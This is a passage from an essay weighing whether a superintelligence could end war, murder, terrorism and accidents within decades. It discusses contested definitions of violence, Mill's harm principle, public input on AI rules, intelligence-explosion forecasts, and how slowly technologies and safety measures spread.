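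Yudkowsky objects that a system based on individual wishes would also be hard to undo. People acting together could decide to give each person a separate say, but individuals acting separately would have no way to rewrite the rules for how they affect one another. A baby's wishes don't include growing up, so a machine that followed only those wishes might never help it become an adult.

Negotiated rules seem the most realistic choice for preventing wars, since governments already know how to make treaties. Their great weakness is that people without power have little influence on them. Taiwan, for example, might be left out of the watchman's protection.

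### Which violence should it stop?

A superintelligence can't end terrorism without deciding who is a terrorist. UN members have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism since 2000 and still disagree about whether it should cover people who fight a foreign occupation. During the war against Islamic State, the United States armed the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria that Turkey, a US ally, considered a terrorist group. Better information would not have settled that dispute, because both governments knew who the fighters were.

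People also disagree about which wars are just. Pacifists reject all of them, while most governments accept the right of self-defence recognised in the UN Charter. A machine told only to minimise deaths in Ukraine might have cut off the defenders' weapons in 2022 if it predicted that a quick Russian victory would kill fewer people. The usual tests for a just war require the harm to be in proportion to the good, but they don't specify how many deaths a country's independence would justify.

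Enforcing peace could mean protecting an unjust government, as South Africa's history shows. In 1960, police at Sharpeville killed at least 69 people who were protesting against apartheid, and the government then banned the African National Congress (ANC). The next year, Nelson Mandela helped found the ANC's armed wing, which began by sabotaging power lines and government buildings. Some of its later attacks killed civilians. One of these, a car bombing in Pretoria in 1983, killed 19 people. Margaret Thatcher called the ANC a typical terrorist organisation in 1987. Mandela became president in 1994, but he stayed on an American terrorism watch list until 2008.

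Many people now defend the ANC's decision to take up arms, though not everything it did. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the ANC's struggle was legitimate but that it had committed gross violations of human rights. A machine that simply stopped political violence in 1961 would have blocked the ANC's sabotage campaign and left apartheid in place. The government enforced apartheid mostly through arrests, evictions and identity checks, which the machine might have treated as ordinary policing.

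A defender of enforced peace could answer that oppressed people don't need violence. Chenoweth and Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time, against 26% for violent ones. The gap may exaggerate the advantage of nonviolence, since people often turn to violence where protest looks hopeless. A machine that also stopped the police from shooting protesters would give peaceful campaigns a better chance, but it would then be deciding how governments may treat their opponents. That requires much more political judgement than stopping invasions.

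### Mill and the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." On this view, the state may stop a man from driving drunk through a town, but not from climbing a mountain because he might fall.

Mill allowed one exception that resembles Fred's boxes. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that will certainly collapse, and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back. This doesn't really violate his freedom, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, the official should warn him and let him choose. Yudkowsky similarly advises human helpers not to override a friend's decision unless the friend would readily agree after hearing the reasons. He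 thinks a superintelligence needs different rules because it can predict people better and, unlike us, didn't evolve a tendency to meddle.

Mill argued that people usually know their own interests better than officials do. That argument is weaker against a superintelligence, which might predict what is good for people better than they can themselves. But Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by using it, and that society learns from people who try different ways of living. A machine that prevented every bad choice would take away both benefits, however accurate its predictions were.

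Mill didn't apply his harm principle to children or, notoriously, to peoples he considered uncivilised, because he thought they weren't yet able to improve through free discussion. A superintelligence might think the same of all humans.

The usual reply to Mill is that people already accept seat belts, vaccines and policing. Seat-belt laws are the best of these examples because belts mainly protect the wearer. Vaccines and police also protect other people, so they don't count against him. When Britain made seat belts compulsory in front seats in 1983, use rose from around 40% to more than 90%, and hardly anyone now wants the law repealed. People may dislike a safety rule in advance and later stop noticing it.

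People don't always get used to safety laws. In 1976, the US Congress stopped penalising states that had no motorcycle helmet law, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened theirs. Wearing a helmet is a greater imposition than wearing a seat belt, and a ban on riding would be greater still. Riders were also able to persuade legislatures to change the law, whereas a superintelligent enforcer might leave nobody able to repeal its rules.

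### How much freedom do people give up for safety?

How much freedom people will give up for safety depends on how afraid they are. The Pew Research Center found that just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 55% of Americans thought it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, only 40% did.

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans soon after the September 11 attacks. People who felt more threatened were more willing to trade liberty for security, but those who distrusted the government were much less willing, however threatened they felt.

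Acceptance of facial recognition varies widely between countries. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between Security and Convenience*, surveyed more than 6,000 internet users. About two thirds of the Chinese respondents accepted the technology, compared with about half of the British and Americans and fewer than four in ten Germans. Some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to criticise a technology that their government uses.

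Those gaps may reflect fixed national values less than they seem to. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan and colleagues collected roughly half a million survey responses in 15 countries during the Covid pandemic. On average, Chinese respondents were more willing than Americans to give up rights for public health. But a large increase in worry about health (one standard deviation) raised people's willingness by two thirds to four fifths of that difference. In every country, people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing than others to give up their rights.

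People would probably accept more surveillance if a superintelligence asked them during a war than if it asked ten years later. If it made the first answer permanent, many people would come to regret it. Surveillance may also go further than people agreed to. Singapore's government said that its Covid contact-tracing system would be used only to trace contacts, and nearly 80% of residents joined. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited that use to serious crimes.

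None of this research tests anything as intrusive as the cameras and microphones Bostrom imagines everyone wearing. People who accept a camera in a railway station may not accept one in the bedroom, and a system that flagged millions of innocent people would give them another reason to object.

### Asking the public

Several AI developers have asked people what rules their systems should follow. Most of these projects ask how a chatbot should behave, a much smaller question than who may use force, but they show how hard it is to turn public opinion into instructions.

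*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid workers who rate a model's answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to let the public write such principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on one another's through the online platform Polis. Researchers then trained a language model to follow the result, and it performed at least as well as a model trained on its developer's own principles. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 project for OpenAI in which another 1,000 Americans ranked priorities for AI safety.

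People agree easily on general principles. The developers of a Swiss language model surveyed residents about a charter of eleven principles, and *Apertus* (2025) reports strong disagreement in only 0.3% of responses. But people who agree on a word may disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied the instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries had written for an AI in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Some of those people asked for facts that experts agree on, while others asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular, and the two requests can conflict.

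Only 21% asked the AI to keep people safe from danger, but the question was open-ended, so the others may not have thought of it. Another 18% objected to an AI that pushes its users towards particular opinions, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions. Of the people who mentioned safety restrictions on what the AI may say, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and the rest were unsure. All these percentages are rough, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately about what the answers meant.

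In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult questions. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Their rankings matched an AI's reading of the company's rules about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Participants judged each case separately and didn't have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, and didn't check the final wording with the participants.

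Disagreement is easier to see when people have to make trade-offs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents debated policy on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed almost at once when they wrote general statements, but conflicts became visible when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. People might likewise agree that a superintelligence should keep them safe and free, but disagree about whether it should ban motorcycles.

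Agents like these could let millions of people take part in negotiations too technical or too secret for them to join directly. But agents told to write more or cooperate less gained influence, so people who knew how to instruct their agents could get more than their share. In another experiment, with 746 Americans, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The other members of the discussion were always AI agents, so the experiment didn't test how people would feel about negotiating with one another. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate the process.

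## Could all this happen within decades?

Consulting the public about an AI's rules, testing the AI and negotiating over its powers all take time. If "within decades" means about thirty years, the deadline is the mid-2050s. By then, someone must have built a superintelligence, people must trust it enough to let it act, and its effects must have reached everyone. Some of this can overlap, since driverless taxis are already spreading without a superintelligence. But a long delay at any stage could use up most of the thirty years.

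### How an intelligence explosion would work

AI companies improve their systems with more computing power and better software, which includes a model's design, training methods and data. New chip factories take years to build, but engineers can change software in a day. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore ask how fast AI could improve if the supply of chips stayed the same.

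They imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research. The chips used to train it could then run a huge number of copies, eventually equivalent to millions of top researchers. At first, a copy might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies might do the work of a few thousand people. The copies would improve the software, which would make them better at research or cheaper to run. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against this loop.

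Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Suppose a doubling of effort multiplies quality by 2^*k*. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of quality takes

2^(1/*k* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *k* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. When *k* is 0.5, each takes twice as long.

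Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two. If the doubling time starts at two months, this is how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take.

| *k* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 170 years |
| 0.8 | about 4 years |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | about 13 months |
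| 2 | about 7 months |

Much of the debate is about whether *k* is above 1, but a claim about decades can still hold if *k* is slightly below 1. At 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the thousandfold improvement still arrives in about four years. The claim fails only if *k* is much lower or there is some other obstacle.

Eth and Davidson conclude, on thin evidence, that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies that *k* is above 1. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a simple estimate of *k*. If effort triples each year, published estimates of software progress at the largest scale, which range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, put *k* between about 0.8 and 2.1.

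Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how fast AI would progress once it could do all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress, at the recent rate, would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. They assumed that software would reach its limits after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, and acknowledged that their inputs involved a fair amount of guesswork.

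### Has it started?

People still do much of the work of AI research, so a different test applies today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI now contributes enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and finds that each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive to sustain that acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

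The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Anthropic's best model of early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

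This calculation is rough, and it doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research. While people still do some of the research, a better model speeds up only the part AI does. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so progress could become self-sustaining soon.

Other evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster, and each further 1% was taking them about 16 hours of work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on an entry from March 2026 and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot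 that helps with the harvest but picks the low-hanging fruit.

AI may be improving faster at choosing what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing one step well is easier than running a whole project.

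### What could slow it down?

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Each new generation of AI can also take months to train.

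Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments and training runs cheaper and faster too. Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to test it directly. A company could give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress, but that would be expensive.

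Some software improvements also work better in larger models, so software progress might stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. These could keep progress going, but they depend on factories and power supplies. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

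AI may also speed up some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps of 50 days each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The whole process still takes 50.5 days, about half as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven speedups to cause growth spurts that fade unless AI also gets better at the slow step.

They think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in a few subjects than in all of them. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can test a peace treaty thousands of times to see how often it holds, so a system that became superhuman at writing software might still be only average at diplomacy.

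### When do forecasters expect it?

One of the best-known early forecasts is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The group has since defined superintelligence as AI that, in virtually every kind of thinking, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional.

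Its later forecasts are less extreme. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expected AI to be able to do all of an AI company's programming by around 2028 to 2030, partly because the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked about an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

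These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because doing one company's programming is much easier than outperforming top professionals in every desk job. They still disagree about the speed of progress. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but the AI Futures Project extrapolates from tasks that are easier to score than most real work.

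Forecasts of the feedback loop vary just as widely. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its successor without help. In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that a key measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029. These forecasts concern different events, and an AI able to build a successor might still do so slowly.

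A superintelligence built in 2030 would leave about 26 years for everything else. One built in 2050 would leave six.

### How long before people let it act?

People may not let a machine do a job until years after it becomes able to. Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, and Waymo opened its fully driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The developers spent much of that time making the cars work and some of it getting permission. Regulators at least had data to judge by, because cars have many small accidents for each fatal one.

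A superintelligence that enforced world peace would start with no track record. Testing alone would take thousands of years to show that it was reliable enough, so governments would have to rely on inspections, simulations and small trials, such as letting it monitor one ceasefire. They might be satisfied after five years, or they might never be satisfied.

The treaty banning chemical weapons shows how slowly governments can move. Work on it began at a UN disarmament conference in 1980, and negotiators agreed on a text in 1992. The treaty came into force in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. The process took 43 years, even though most armies no longer considered the weapons very useful. AI could have shortened the drafting and perhaps found a faster way to destroy the weapons, but it's less clear that it could have made governments decide sooner.

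Emergencies can shorten all this. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year, and Amodei thinks roughly two months would have been enough. A government that feared an imminent nuclear war might hand power to an AI it would otherwise have tested for a decade.

There might also be no waiting period if a company or government put its system in charge without asking anyone. The timetable would then be much easier to meet, but people would be less likely to get an outcome they wanted.

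### Amodei's five limits

Amodei is optimistic in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he rejects the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can speed up.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and people talk at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Historians of nuclear crises have a similar problem.
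- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster can see only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, as Amodei thinks happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** No software can make a lorry stop instantly on a wet road.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, better tests on cells could replace some slow experiments on animals. He guesses AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

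A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this may be too cautious, because machines would put far more intellectual work into each obstacle than civilisation has ever put into anything, and no one can be sure they wouldn't find a way past it. That's a fair point about laboratory work, but it is much weaker where the obstacle is people's consent, because a friendly AI isn't supposed to get around that.

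### How fast would the benefits spread?

Amodei thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He points out that the market brought mobile phones to sub-Saharan Africa quickly, and that some health campaigns don't require treating each person. For instance, releasing altered mosquitoes might end malaria.

Reaching all of the world's poorest people could take much longer than reaching half of them. If the share not yet reached halved every ten years, reaching 99% would take about 66 years, or about 33 if it halved every five. Amodei worries that some people will refuse the new treatments, and he doesn't think it would be ethical to force them.

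He is less confident about economic growth, which could prevent many accidents because poor countries often can't afford safer roads, homes and childcare. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, which would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. At 4% a year, the same rise would take 47 years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't guarantee faster use. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

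Electricity is one of their main examples. At first, factory owners just replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill, because users need real-world evidence and have good reason to be careful. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

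Early business surveys fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But the technology is in its early years and keeps improving. Unlike electricity, AI can also help people adopt it, by redesigning the factory and training the staff. Their timetable seems most reliable where the slow part is making expensive equipment or changing laws, and least reliable where a customer only has to download something.

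### Replacing the world's vehicles

Vehicles are expensive equipment. The world has roughly 1.6 billion cars, lorries and buses, and people bought about 95 million new ones in 2024, according to the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers. Suppose that from tomorrow every new vehicle could drive itself, and each one replaced an old one. Replacing them all would take

1,600 / 95 ≈ 17 years.

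If a third of the new vehicles went to people who hadn't owned one before, it would take about 25 years.

In practice, the self-driving share of new vehicles would rise gradually. Suppose it climbs steadily from zero to 100% over twenty years, while yearly sales stay the same and every vehicle lasts 17 years. Half of the vehicles on the road would then be self-driving after about 18 and a half years, and the last human-driven one would be scrapped after 37 years. Many old cars end up in poor countries, where mechanics keep them running for much longer. If the last human-driven cars survived for 30 years, the full change would take 50 years.

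Driverless taxis could greatly shorten the time needed to replace the world's cars. A typical American car covers about 11,000 miles a year, and a busy taxi might cover 55,000. If one taxi could replace five cars, the world would need only 320 million taxis, which is less than four years' production. However, most commuters want to travel at the same time of day, so one taxi may not be able to replace five cars at rush hour. Lorries already spend much of the day on the road, so there is less scope to replace several with one.

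A superintelligence might also design cheap kits to convert old cars, or factories that build new ones much faster. Car makers have switched production quickly before. In 1942, American manufacturers went from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft within months, because their government ordered them to.

None of these figures include motorcycles, the only motor transport many families can afford. According to WHO, about a fifth of people killed on the roads are riders of motorcycles and other powered two- and three-wheelers.

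### Smallpox and seat belts

Eradicating smallpox took nearly two centuries counting from Edward Jenner's test of his vaccine in 1796, or ten years counting from the start of WHO's intensified campaign in 1967. The disease was still infecting more than ten million people a year when that campaign began, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

By the 1960s, manufacturers could make a dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, and a cheap forked needle made vaccination easy to teach. Teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated everyone nearby. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate, because animals didn't carry it and victims had an obvious rash.

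Polio has been harder to eradicate. In 1988, governments resolved to do it by 2000. Cases fell by more than 99%, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust have kept vaccinators away from some children. Amodei mentions both diseases as reasons for optimism about health. Polio looks like the better comparison for eliminating violence or accidents, since the last cases are in the places outsiders find hardest to reach.

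Seat belt use spread slowly even in a rich country at peace. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other car makers use the design for free. In the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore a belt, although nearly every car had them, and use didn't pass 90% until 2016. Belts were cheap and effective, but most drivers didn't wear them until states passed laws and the police enforced them.

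### Which deaths could end in time?

Work on preventing **road crashes** doesn't have to wait for a superintelligence. The technical problem is to make driverless vehicles work in snow, on unmarked roads and in chaotic traffic. Once that is solved, the main obstacle is replacing the vehicles people drive now. If sales of driverless cars took off in 2035 and followed the gradual path above, the last human-driven cars would disappear in the 2070s. Rich countries could see a sharp fall in deaths by the 2050s, or sooner if driverless taxis spread quickly. Eliminating road deaths worldwide by the 2050s is very unlikely.

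**Falls** have the clearest technical bottleneck, because the medicine to keep old people strong doesn't exist yet, so they are a good test of Amodei's optimism. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 and sped up biology as much as he expects, the treatments might exist by 2040 and reach much of the world by the 2050s. A pill would spread faster than a car. But if the Forecasting Research Institute's median date is right, the research would barely have begun by the deadline.

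We already know how to prevent most deaths from drowning, burns and poisoning, so the obstacle is getting money and staff to the right places. Governments could prevent many of these deaths within ten years, but the last ones would be harder to prevent because they depend on conditions in millions of separate homes.

The world's **murder** rate currently halves about every 43 years. At that pace, it would take about 200 years to fall to Japan's level. To get there in 30 years, it would have to halve every six and a half years.

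By official figures, El Salvador's murder rate fell from about 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.9 in 2024, in less than a decade. Part of the fall came before 2022, when the government declared a state of emergency. It has since jailed more than 80,000 people, many of them without trial, and its figures leave out killings by the security forces. So a government can cut murder very quickly without a superintelligence if people accept the means, though many people elsewhere wouldn't accept these.

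**Terrorism** could fall sharply as soon as the wars around it ended, though Iraq's 99% drop took 18 years. Keeping deaths near zero is harder to put a date on, because defenders would have to keep up as long as people kept inventing things attackers could use.

The obstacles to ending **war** are almost entirely political, and political change can be fast. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and in 1951 they signed a treaty to pool their coal and steel. A war between them now seems absurd. But that change followed Germany's total defeat, and American troops protected both countries while it happened.

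Peace among states also needs far fewer people to cooperate than road safety does. An enforcer would need the consent of a few major powers, or enough strength to act without it, while road safety would require replacing 1.6 billion vehicles. If the major powers agreed, wars between states could end before the last human-driven car is scrapped. Civil wars would take longer to end because they involve hundreds of armed groups as well as governments. If the major powers refused, the earlier arrival of a superintelligence would only give them more time to change their minds.
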